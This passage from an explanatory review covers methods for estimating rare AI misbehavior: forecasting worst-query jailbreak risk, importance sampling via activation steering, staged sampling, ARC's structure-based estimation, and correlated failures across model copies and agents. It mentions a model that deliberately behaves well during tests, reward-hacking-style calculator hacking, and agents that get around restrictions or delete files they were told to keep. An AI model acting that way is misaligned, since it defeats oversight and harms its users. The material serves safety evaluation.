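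The log-normal baseline is a simpler method that fits a bell curve to *all* the scores and reads the extremes off that curve, so the many typical queries determine its forecast for the rare ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 1.7 | 2.4 |
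| Behavior frequency, dangerous substances (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behavior frequency, power-seeking and similar choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method was clearly better, especially at estimating behavior frequencies, where the baseline was typically off by a factor of about 10,000. The baseline's error there rose from 3.31 with 100 test queries to 4.04 with 1,000, probably because the extra typical queries tied the curve more closely to typical behavior.

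The results are less reassuring in absolute terms, since an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The share within a factor of ten rose to 86% in favorable conditions, when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

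The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, while the baseline did so in 72%. When the group used its forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack queries, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further ahead they extended.

In most of these experiments, the group computed the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, because measuring an elicitation probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. A single pass through the model gives this number exactly, however small it is. But the number excludes the same instructions in different words, so it can be far below the probability of any useful answer.

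A smaller experiment avoided the shortcut by sampling 100 answers, or in some cases 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, and they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. This is the most realistic result in the paper, but it concerns fairly common misbehavior, since with 500 answers per query the smallest elicitation probability that can register is one in 500.

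### How far the line can go

The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, with only slightly more extrapolation on the plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and an error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate with each one.

The worked example shows how much depends on a few queries. Keep the tenth-highest elicitation probability at one in a million, change only the highest, and draw the line through those two points:

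| Highest of 1,000 test queries | Forecast for 100,000 queries | Forecast for a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 90% |

Whether a test of 1,000 queries includes one especially risky query is largely luck. A line fitted to all ten points would move less than this, because the other eight also constrain it, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the particular test set. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates, which the published forecasts lack.

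A line fitted to test results can't account for a type of query that the test didn't include. In the concentrated model described earlier, only one query in 10,000 could elicit the misbehavior, so a test of 1,000 queries would include no such query 90% of the time. In those cases, every measured probability would be zero, and so would the forecast. Real models are less extreme, but a jailbreak that works through an unusual mechanism could elicit misbehavior with a much higher probability than a line fitted to ordinary queries would predict.

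The experiments also used the same kind of query in test and deployment, whereas real attackers change their queries when they fail. One remedy the paper proposes is to keep forecasting after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. The forecast line would be based on current queries and need less extrapolation.

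### Borrowing answers from a less safe model

The forecasting method depends on accurate measurements of elicitation probability, which Angell and colleagues aimed to make more efficient. For reworded requests, they use importance sampling, in which the tester samples from an altered version of the target model that misbehaves often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration.

The correction relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every answer. For each sampled answer, the tester divides its probability under the target model by its probability under the altered one. This ratio is the answer's weight. An answer that the alteration made 5,000 times more likely gets a weight of 1/5,000. With k samples, the estimated elicitation probability is

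(1/k) × Σ B(o) × P_target(o) / P_altered(o)

where B(o) is 1 for a misbehavior and 0 otherwise, as before.

A target model might answer a query harmfully once in 10,000 times, while the altered model does so half the time. If the alteration raised the probability of every harmful answer by the same factor, each would have a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model would be harmful, and the estimate would be 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 samples from the target model, the tester would see no harmful answers 95% of the time.

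Angell and colleagues create the altered model by activation steering. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference between the two, and add it to the activity while the model writes. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but also answers less typical of the target. If the target would almost never write most of them, their weights are close to zero, a few large weights dominate the sum, and the estimate varies widely between runs. To limit this, the group blends the steered model's word probabilities with the target's, and can also let the steered model write only the opening of an answer before the target takes over. They choose the settings with an automatic search on 10% of the queries.

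On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Across all the experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for estimating rates of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer of the two.

These checks only cover rates down to about one in 10,000, because there were too few ordinary samples in the reference to measure anything rarer. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 samples contain only about ten cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. The group left out requests for which the reference samples contained no harmful answers, so very low estimates, such as 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, have no direct confirmation. The mathematics guarantees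 that the estimates are right on average over many runs, but a single run will come out too low if the steered model rarely writes the kind of harmful answer that the target model would.

Mistakes by the judge can also cause large errors. In the example with 500 samples, the altered model is half as likely as the target to give an ordinary harmless answer, so such an answer has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one of them, it adds 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, to the estimate of an elicitation probability that is really 0.01%.

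The group then predicted the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries it had not yet examined. It put 30% of its 7,725 reworded requests in a test set, estimated the share of queries with an elicitation probability below a threshold τ, and raised that share to the power n to get the chance that all n remaining queries stay below τ. The predictions were accurate, but the task was much easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The remaining set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the random split would have put versions of nearly every request in both.

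Importance sampling needs access to the model's weights. Developers have this for their own models, but outside evaluators usually don't.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It estimates the probability of an extreme event by multiplying the probability of a mild version by the probability of a worse version given the mild one, and so on up to the extreme. A one-in-1,000 chance, for example, can be split into three one-in-ten chances, each of which a tester can measure with a modest number of samples.

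One of the paper's experiments estimated how often Olmo-3-7B would write an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. The method sent the model 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 479 tokens. It then made small random changes to the 100 prompts that produced those answers, keeping a changed prompt only if its answer still reached 479 tokens. It also accepted changes in proportions that preserve the original mix of prompts, since otherwise the probabilities would not multiply correctly. In this second group, the longest tenth of the answers had at least 992 tokens. The method built a third group from the prompts that produced them, and 38.5% of its answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.385, or 0.385%.

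The procedure took 2,800 answers. Ordinary sampling with the same number of answers would have found about 11 cases, enough for a rough estimate, so the procedure's advantage is modest at this rate, but it grows quickly for rarer events. At one in a million, the procedure would need about 5,500 answers, while an ordinary test would need several million. The estimates were confirmed against ordinary sampling in only four cases, and the paper claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities those cases cover.

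Staged sampling requires a misbehavior that varies by degree, like the two in the study, answer length and repetition. An agent either deletes a file or doesn't, so a tester would first have to invent a score that rises as the agent gets closer to deleting it.

The probabilities are also not deployment rates, as the paper warns. Its prompts are 40-token strings that a formula generates from random numbers and a second model's vocabulary, and ordinary users would hardly ever type anything like them. Phi-4-reasoning wrote at least 20,000 tokens in answer to each of the 200 prompts it received, which doesn't happen every time someone asks it a question. Changing only the second model moved one Nvidia model's result from 0.9% to 54.5%. The method can still compare models on the same strange prompts. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 0.03%, though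 each ran at its own reasoning setting.

### Estimating without a single bad example

Importance sampling and staged sampling both have to produce the misbehavior at some point. For some systems, that may be impossible even when the probability is easy to calculate. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is infeasible, but the codes behave as if they were random, so the probability of any one of them is about 1 in 2^256.

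The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has been trying to estimate how often neural networks will produce behaviors too rare to show up in tests, by reasoning from the networks' internal structure. If this works, developers could estimate the risk of a catastrophe that no tester can trigger, including one caused by a model that deliberately behaves well during tests.

The original proposal works through a network layer by layer, where each layer turns one list of numbers into another. It starts with a description of the whole population of inputs, such as the average of each number and how the numbers vary together, rather than with individual inputs. It calculates an approximate description of the numbers after the first layer, uses that to calculate the next, and continues to the last layer. A second network, the catastrophe detector, then labels each output, and the final description gives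 the probability of the catastrophic label.

Every step of this method is an approximation, and the best approximation for typical inputs may leave out what matters for rare ones. ARC gives the example of an internal feature that tracks lethality. The feature would be crucial for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing everyday behavior, so a method designed for a good overall fit may drop it. When ARC published the proposal, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling.

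The first experimental comparison, in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, had the same outcome. Each method had to estimate how often a tiny language model of one, two or four layers would pick a given token as its top choice, over eight kinds of random text. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about the computation needed to run the model 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

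ARC's main alternative to importance sampling records the model's internal state for random inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. Ten thousand recorded states yield 100 million artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of those that would produce the token. This did better than ordinary sampling but worse than both versions of importance sampling that ARC tried. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

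The setting was also very different from one where misbehavior would be dangerous. The inputs were random strings of independent tokens, and the misbehavior was outputting a single token. ARC notes that a developer could block that token with a filter.

In 2025, ARC reorganized its research around a more precise goal, described in *Competing with sampling*. It wants a method that uses a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. ARC expects such a method to do much better than sampling on highly structured networks. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, about 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, whose product is 10^−18. Direct sampling would take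 about 10^18 samples.

If the analysis is wrong and the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC therefore wants to derive the independence from an explanation of how the network works. This explanation might be as large as the network and as hard for a person to read, and a computer program would use it to make the estimate.

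Progress so far has been on much simpler objects than chatbots. ARC reported a method that matches sampling for a geometric problem with randomly chosen boundaries. It also had a working demonstration and an unfinished proof for networks with random weights, and a partial solution for two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained. None of this was ready for publication at the time. No result covers a fully trained language model, so the approach can't yet estimate the risk of any system in use.

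### How easily tail estimates mislead

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, examined the related practice of comparing models by the shape of their tails as well as by their averages. The usual measure of shape is the tail index ξ, which is positive for heavy tails like the Pareto distribution's, zero for tails that fall off exponentially, and negative for tails with an upper limit. Zhou had four small open models each complete 30,000 text openings, scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier, and tested whether ξ revealed any difference between models that the average and the overall size of the tail did not.

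Before the main runs, Zhou fixed a set of checks that any positive finding would have to pass. They caught three false results:

- *Too few samples.* In a pilot with 2,000 openings, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 openings, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. A standard test of how well the curve fitted the data had found nothing wrong with the pilot.
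- *Scores with a ceiling.* The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and many toxic texts pile up just below 1. On this scale, the tails looked very heavy, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no ceiling, ξ was between −0.18 and 0.
- *A lucky cutoff.* The estimate depends on where the tail begins. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, two models appeared to differ. At the 95th, 96th, 98th and 99th, no pair did.

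None of the six pairs of models passed the checks. This is weaker evidence for "no difference" than it sounds, because only one pair was similar enough in other respects for a fair comparison. That pair's difference was 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and Zhou calculates that the checks would detect a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time. The study is better evidence that false findings are easy to produce than that tail shapes are all alike.

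It applies most directly to claims that one model's severe outputs are heavier-tailed than another's. Zhou does not discuss the method of Jones and colleagues, which never estimates ξ because it assumes an exponential tail for its score and fits only the position and slope of the line. The score also removes the ceiling on probabilities, much as Zhou's log-odds do.

The other two problems do apply to it. Zhou requires at least 500 observations in the tail, while Jones and colleagues use ten. By the formula in Zhou's paper, ten observations would leave ξ uncertain by about ±0.3, which is too much to show whether the tail is exponential, as assumed. Using the top ten is also a choice of cutoff, and a line through the top five or the top 20 might have a different slope. A developer could repeat the forecast with several cutoffs and distrust it if the results disagree. Jones and colleagues did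 compare their forecasts with results from much larger sets of queries, which is a stronger check than any test of fit, but they could only do this over three orders of magnitude.

Zhou's criticism doesn't apply to importance sampling for a single query or to RareTrap's staged counts, because neither fits a curve to the tail. ARC's bell-curve baseline does extrapolate from typical values to extreme ones, and it performed about as badly as the criticism suggests. The rule of three avoids the problem because it requires no assumption about the tail's shape, which is also why it needs so many tests.

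## Shared causes and the assumption of independence

A developer who knew a model's exact misbehavior rate still could not calculate the aggregate risk from that number alone. If the average rate is one in a million and the deployment has a billion interactions, the chance of at least one misbehavior could be anywhere from one in a million to 100%, depending on how misbehaviors in different interactions are related.

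### What the rate alone implies

Two limits hold whatever the interactions have in common. The aggregate risk is at least p, because the first interaction alone goes wrong with probability p. It is also at most np. Adding up the n separate probabilities counts an outcome with one misbehavior once and an outcome with several misbehaviors several times, so the sum can exceed the risk but never fall short of it. Since no probability exceeds 1,

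p ≤ aggregate risk ≤ the smaller of 1 and np

The risk of at least one failure can reach either its lower or its upper limit, depending on how the interactions are related. If one hidden fact about the model makes either every interaction go wrong or none, the risk stays at p, the chance that a single interaction goes wrong, however long the deployment runs. An example of the upper limit is a bug that appears each time a counter of interactions reaches a million and resets. If nobody knows where the counter started, each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the bug, but any million consecutive interactions include exactly one failure. The risk over those million interactions is therefore 100%, compared with 63% under independence.

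Independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic assumption. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n can understate the risk by a factor of 1.6 at most, as it does for the counter, but it can overstate the risk a millionfold, as it does at a billion interactions when one hidden fact decides every outcome. Near-certainty thus depends on independence, or something close to it, as well as scale.

"Something close to it" has a precise meaning. Let c be the average probability that one interaction goes wrong, given that another one did. A standard inequality in probability theory then guarantees that

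aggregate risk ≥ np / (1 + (n − 1)c)

Let p be the probability that an interaction produces misbehavior, and c the probability that it does given that another interaction has. If interactions are independent, c equals p, and at a rate of one in a million, the guaranteed minimum probability of at least one misbehavior in a billion interactions is 99.9%. If c is one in 1,000, that minimum is only 0.1%. In very large deployments the minimum approaches p/c, so a developer needs to know how much one misbehavior raises the chance of another.

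### A flaw that every copy has or lacks

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that training has left a model with a flaw that makes it misbehave once per 1,000 interactions. Without the flaw, it never misbehaves. The average rate is again one in a million.

| Interactions | Expected count | Risk if independent at the average rate | Risk with the possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
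| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | 0.1% |

At a billion interactions, there is a 99.9% chance that the model never misbehaves and a 0.1% chance that it misbehaves about a million times. The expected count is 1,000, which is far from either outcome. More traffic can't raise the chance of any misbehavior above 0.1%, because traffic doesn't affect whether the model has the underlying flaw.

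The expected count equals the aggregate risk multiplied by the average number of misbehaviors in the cases where there are any. If a shared cause lowers the risk and leaves the rate unchanged, that average must rise by the same factor. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm. If a single event would be a catastrophe, a 0.1% risk is far better than near-certainty. For small harms that add up, the expected total is the same. Some harms are also worse when they occur together. For example, a bank that can absorb 1,000 wrongful payments might not survive a million.

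In this example, the model's true rate is either zero or one in 1,000. The average of one in a million reflects the developer's uncertainty about which it is. Once the developer knows the true rate, the interactions are independent. The error is putting the average into the formula as if it were the known rate.

This flaw would also be easy to find. A test of 3,000 interactions would reveal it 95% of the time, and a clean result would lower the chance that the model has it from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. A more worrying case has the same average rate but a 1-in-10 chance of a flaw that causes misbehavior once in 100,000 interactions. The same test would miss that flaw 97% of the time, and a billion interactions would carry a 10% risk of about 10,000 misbehaviors.

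### Why uncertainty about the rate lowers the risk

Both flaws are instances of Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages. Let R be the model's true rate, which is uncertain but has an average of p, and assume that interactions are independent for any given value of R. At a rate of r, the chance of a clean record is (1 − r)^n. As r rises, this chance falls steeply at first and then levels off, which makes the curve convex. For a convex curve, the average of the values is never below the value at the average:

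average of (1 − R)^n ≥ (1 − p)^n

The aggregate risk is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, and for more than one interaction it equals that only if the rate is known exactly. Suppose R is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The chance of no misbehavior in a million interactions is 100% in the first case and 13.5% in the second, which averages 57%. If the rate were known to be one in a million, that chance would be 37%. The risk is thus 43% instead of 63%, and it can never exceed 50%, however many interactions there are, because half the time R is zero.

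Jensen's inequality matters only for uncertainty that all the interactions share. Differences between queries average out when each interaction's query is drawn independently.

A permanent ceiling on the risk also requires a real chance that the rate is zero, or so low that no deployment would reveal it. The earlier example of 100,000 clean tests has no such ceiling, because every rate had seemed equally plausible beforehand. After those tests, the expected rate is about one in 100,000. If that were the known rate, the chance that the next billion interactions are all clean would be about one in 10^4,343. Because the rate is uncertain, the chance is instead one in 10,000, but it still shrinks toward zero as the deployment grows.

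### Misbehavior in groups

Other shared causes affect a group of interactions and then go away. For example, a user who finds a working jailbreak may use it 100 times before a filter stops it. If misbehaviors always came in independent groups of 100 and the average rate were still one in a million, a new group would start on average once per 100 million interactions.

| Interactions | Independent | Groups of 100 | Possible flaw |
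|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | practically 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 99.995% | 0.1% |

With groups of 100, the risk needs 100 times as many interactions to reach any given level, so it passes 95% at 300 million interactions instead of 3 million. It still approaches certainty as the volume grows, whereas the risk from the possible flaw stays far below certainty at any volume.

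Statisticians measure this kind of clustering with the extremal index, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) gives the example of daily temperatures, where a cluster of extremes may be a heatwave, and credits Leadbetter with showing in 1983 that the average cluster size approaches 1/θ. Clusters of three correspond to an index of 1/3, and groups of 100 to an index of 0.01. An index of 1 means no clustering. Applied to misbehavior, the approximate formula for the risk becomes

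aggregate risk ≈ 1 − e^(−θnp)

According to *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026), the number of clusters is about the extremal index θ times the number of extreme events, and the probability that a given event belongs to a cluster that has already begun is 1 − θ. At θ = 0.01, an operator would see a thousand misbehaviors in about ten clusters, and 99 in 100 would follow closely on another. A developer could estimate the average cluster size by adapting the definition in *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021), dividing the log into blocks of equal length and averaging the number of misbehaviors in the blocks that contain any.

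The formula assumes that clusters stay the same size as traffic grows, which won't always be true. If a faulty update causes misbehavior for one day, doubling the traffic doubles the number of misbehaviors that day but does not add another faulty day, so the index halves and the risk stays the same. Suppose one day in 1,000 has such an update. The chance of at least one faulty day is then about 31% in a year and 67% in three years, whether the service handles one billion or ten billion messages a day.

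### Separate programs with the same faults

Software engineers were the first to test rigorously how common shared causes are. They studied the kind of fault-tolerant software described earlier, also called N-version programming, in which separately written versions of a program vote on each result.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the full journal article on the classic experiment by Knight and Leveson. They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from one specification and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. In 1984, each program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more.

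The programs were very reliable individually. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, a figure calculated from the paper's test statistic. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. A shared university did not explain this, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities.

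Two of the programs show how this happened. Each had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at any one of the points is either zero or 180 degrees. The two programmers had never discussed the problem with each other, but both forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

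Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating its methods and claims. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, and their results support the original finding. They gave the same specification to coding agents built on 23 models and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the failing programs had computed the wrong kind of circle around three points.

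Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the 387 came from one very poor program, which the other two in a group could outvote, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

An experiment can reject independence much more easily than confirm it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Confirming that joint failures are rare enough would take the billions of hours of testing that using separate versions was meant to avoid.

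### Common-cause models

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors do not assume that duplicate safety equipment fails independently. They use common-cause models, of which the simplest is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of a component's failures also disable all its duplicates, for example because a flood or a maintenance error affects them all. If each of two pumps fails with probability q, the probability that both fail is about

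((1 − β)q)² + βq

With q at one in 1,000 and β at 5%, both pumps fail together about once in 20,000 times instead of once in a million. A third identical pump would hardly help, because the term βq does not get smaller. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. They add that hardware designers look for such common failures and change the design to remove them, instead of relying on duplication alone.

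The same calculation applies to the safeguards around an AI system. In the earlier example, three independent safeguards that each fail once in 100 times all fail together once in a million times. If 10% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they all fail together about once in 1,000 times. In a billion interactions with 1,000 expected misbehaviors, this raises the chance that at least one misbehavior gets past every safeguard from 0.1% to 63%, assuming the misbehaviors are independent. Dependence between safeguards therefore raises the aggregate risk, while dependence between interactions tends to lower it.

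### Errors that different models share

Using many different AI models could limit the harm a single flaw causes. Suppose ten models each handle a tenth of a billion interactions, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of the flaw described earlier. The risk that at least one has it rises from 0.1% to about 1%, but each flawed model would misbehave about 100,000 times instead of a million. The expected total number of misbehaviors is still 1,000. Using different models therefore makes misbehavior more likely to occur but usually smaller in scale, but only if the models don't tend to have the same flaws.

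In practice, different models' errors overlap a good deal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

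Comparing shared errors with what random choice would produce can overstate the dependence between models, because one wrong answer may be more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this by measuring how strongly other models converged on the same wrong answer to each question. Pairs among their 38 models still shared more errors than chance would explain. They also estimated how differently two models produce text by measuring how much one model's answers helped a compression program shorten the other's. The excess of shared errors was about half as large among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones.

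The aggregate risk that at least one model fails depends on more than individual failure rates and pairwise correlations. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and every pair fails independently. If the third model fails exactly when only one of the other two does, a quarter of the questions produce no failures. If it instead fails exactly when the other two both fail or both succeed, every question produces at least one failure, and all three models fail on a quarter of them. The individual rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but the aggregate risk is 75% in the first and 100% in the second.

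Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and looks for it in real data. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would noticeably change the measured rate.

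Voting among models has the same limits as voting among programs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, because a vote that gives weak models the same weight as the best one can be less accurate than the best model alone, even when the errors are independent.

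Kim and colleagues showed in a simulation how a shared cause can keep an event from becoming nearly certain. They had up to 20 firms each use a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms and independent rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some overlap is reasonable, because a weak résumé is itself a shared cause, but the formula for independent chances would still have greatly underestimated how many applicants got no interviews.

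### How far copies of one model are independent

Copies of the same model should have even more in common than different models do. The best measurements come from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems and simulated voting among the solutions. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, but only 24% when all five solutions came from one model. Changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases such as the largest permitted input, which matters because much rare misbehavior may depend on unusual inputs.

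These experiments all gave the same problem to several models or copies, though. A hard problem can make every copy fail even if their random choices are independent. In a deployment with a new query each time, such failures would be spread across the traffic like any others. They would cluster only if many users sent the same hard query at about the same time.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, ran a more relevant test of whether one model's failures on different questions occur together. Small models answered sets of questions in 30 to 100 rounds, and Ali checked whether certain questions tended to be right or wrong in the same rounds. In 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed (the number that starts the computer's sequence of random choices), Ali detected no link. Links appeared when all the questions in a round shared a seed or the same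 worked examples in the prompt. The test would usually have missed a cause that affected only a few questions, and the models were far smaller than commercial ones. Within those limits, the result supports the assumption that interactions are independent once the rate is known.

Standing instructions are one possible shared cause of misbehavior. Commercial chatbots usually put the same instructions in front of every conversation, so one bad sentence in them can affect all users at once. Changes to those instructions may explain some of the week-to-week variation that Williams and colleagues found in ChatGPT's misbehavior rates. A formula with one fixed rate would miss this variation, even if each week's conversations were independent.

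*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects a small number of similar models to power many agents, because leading models are expensive to build, and warns that these agents would share weaknesses and biases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly warns about agents with the same underlying model or tools, but describes the evidence of shared failures in deployed systems as limited. Agents that influence one another can also fail together even if they had no common flaw at the start.

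### The comparison with human populations

Large human populations also make rare wrongdoing nearly certain. If one adult in a million commits a particular crime each year, a country with 300 million adults will have about 300 cases a year, and the chance of a year without any is practically zero. People don't usually see this as a reason to reduce the population, so a reader could reasonably ask why the same arithmetic should count against an AI system.

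The objection is right that near-certainty alone is not a reason to avoid using a system. People accept many risks that are certain to cause harm somewhere, because the harm is limited and institutions can deal with it. But those institutions rely on fairly steady numbers. If the 300 crimes have separate causes, the yearly total will typically be within about 17 of 300, and the police and courts can plan for it. A flaw shared by 300 million copies of a model could also average 300 cases a year, but with no cases in 999 years out of 1,000 and 300,000 in the remaining one.

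People's mistakes can also have shared causes, including panics, fashions and orders from a common superior, and the students in the missile experiment made the same mistakes without talking to each other. But some evidence suggests that AI models' errors are more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three leading language models on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the gap may be larger or smaller than it looks. The three models came from different companies, whereas copies of a single model share all their weights, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

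Shared weights also make correction easier. A developer that repairs a model it hosts can replace every copy at once, whereas arresting one criminal does nothing about the other 299. Suppose a flaw causes misbehavior once per 1,000 messages in a service with 3 billion messages a day. It would cause 3 million misbehaviors on the first day. Even if people reported only one in 1,000 of them, the developer would receive 3,000 reports that day. A repair after two weeks would limit the total to 42 million, compared with about 1.1 billion if the flaw lasted a full year.

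This advantage depends on people noticing the misbehavior and on the harm done before the repair being small enough to survive. A new version can bring a new flaw to every copy just as quickly, as happened when calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot repair the copies that other people run on their own computers.

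## Agents that act in long sequences and influence one another

A chatbot usually answers a question and stops, but an AI agent may take thousands of steps on one task, each building on the steps before it. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of misbehaving at each step and the steps are independent, a run of 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of containing at least one misbehavior. A hundred such runs contain a million steps, so the chance of at least one misbehavior among them is about 63%.

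Steps within a run are rarely independent, though. An agent's early decision to get around a restriction can lead to a hundred forbidden steps. If misbehaviors always come in groups of 100 like this, and the average is still one per million steps, the chance of at least one misbehavior over 100 runs falls from 63% to 1%, as in the earlier example.

An agent may also notice a mistake and undo it. This can save the task and limit the harm, but the misbehavior still happened. A coding agent that deletes a file its user told it to leave alone has misbehaved once, even if it then restores the file from a backup. Self-correction lowers the aggregate risk only if the agent abandons a bad plan before acting on it.

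### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

The best-known argument about long sequences concerns mistakes in general. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models are unsuited to long outputs because they write one token at a time and every token can go wrong. If each token has an independent probability e of a fatal error, an output of n tokens is fully correct with probability

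(1 − e)^n

This is the formula for a clean record, with tokens in place of interactions. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which disputes the argument, gives the usual example of a 1% error rate per token, at which a 100-token text is correct only 37% of the time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, expresses the same decay as a half-life of about 70 tokens, or 700 if the error rate is 0.1%. Improving a model therefore helps little. In its summary of LeCun's case, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* notes that halving the error rate, which would be a great achievement, only doubles the length of text a model can write coherently.

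Miranda accepts the algebra but identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

*Beyond Exponential Decay* attacks the first assumption. It proposes that errors are concentrated in a small number of key tokens, which hold a long text together, while the rest are nearly always right. With k key tokens among n, the chance of a correct text is

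(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

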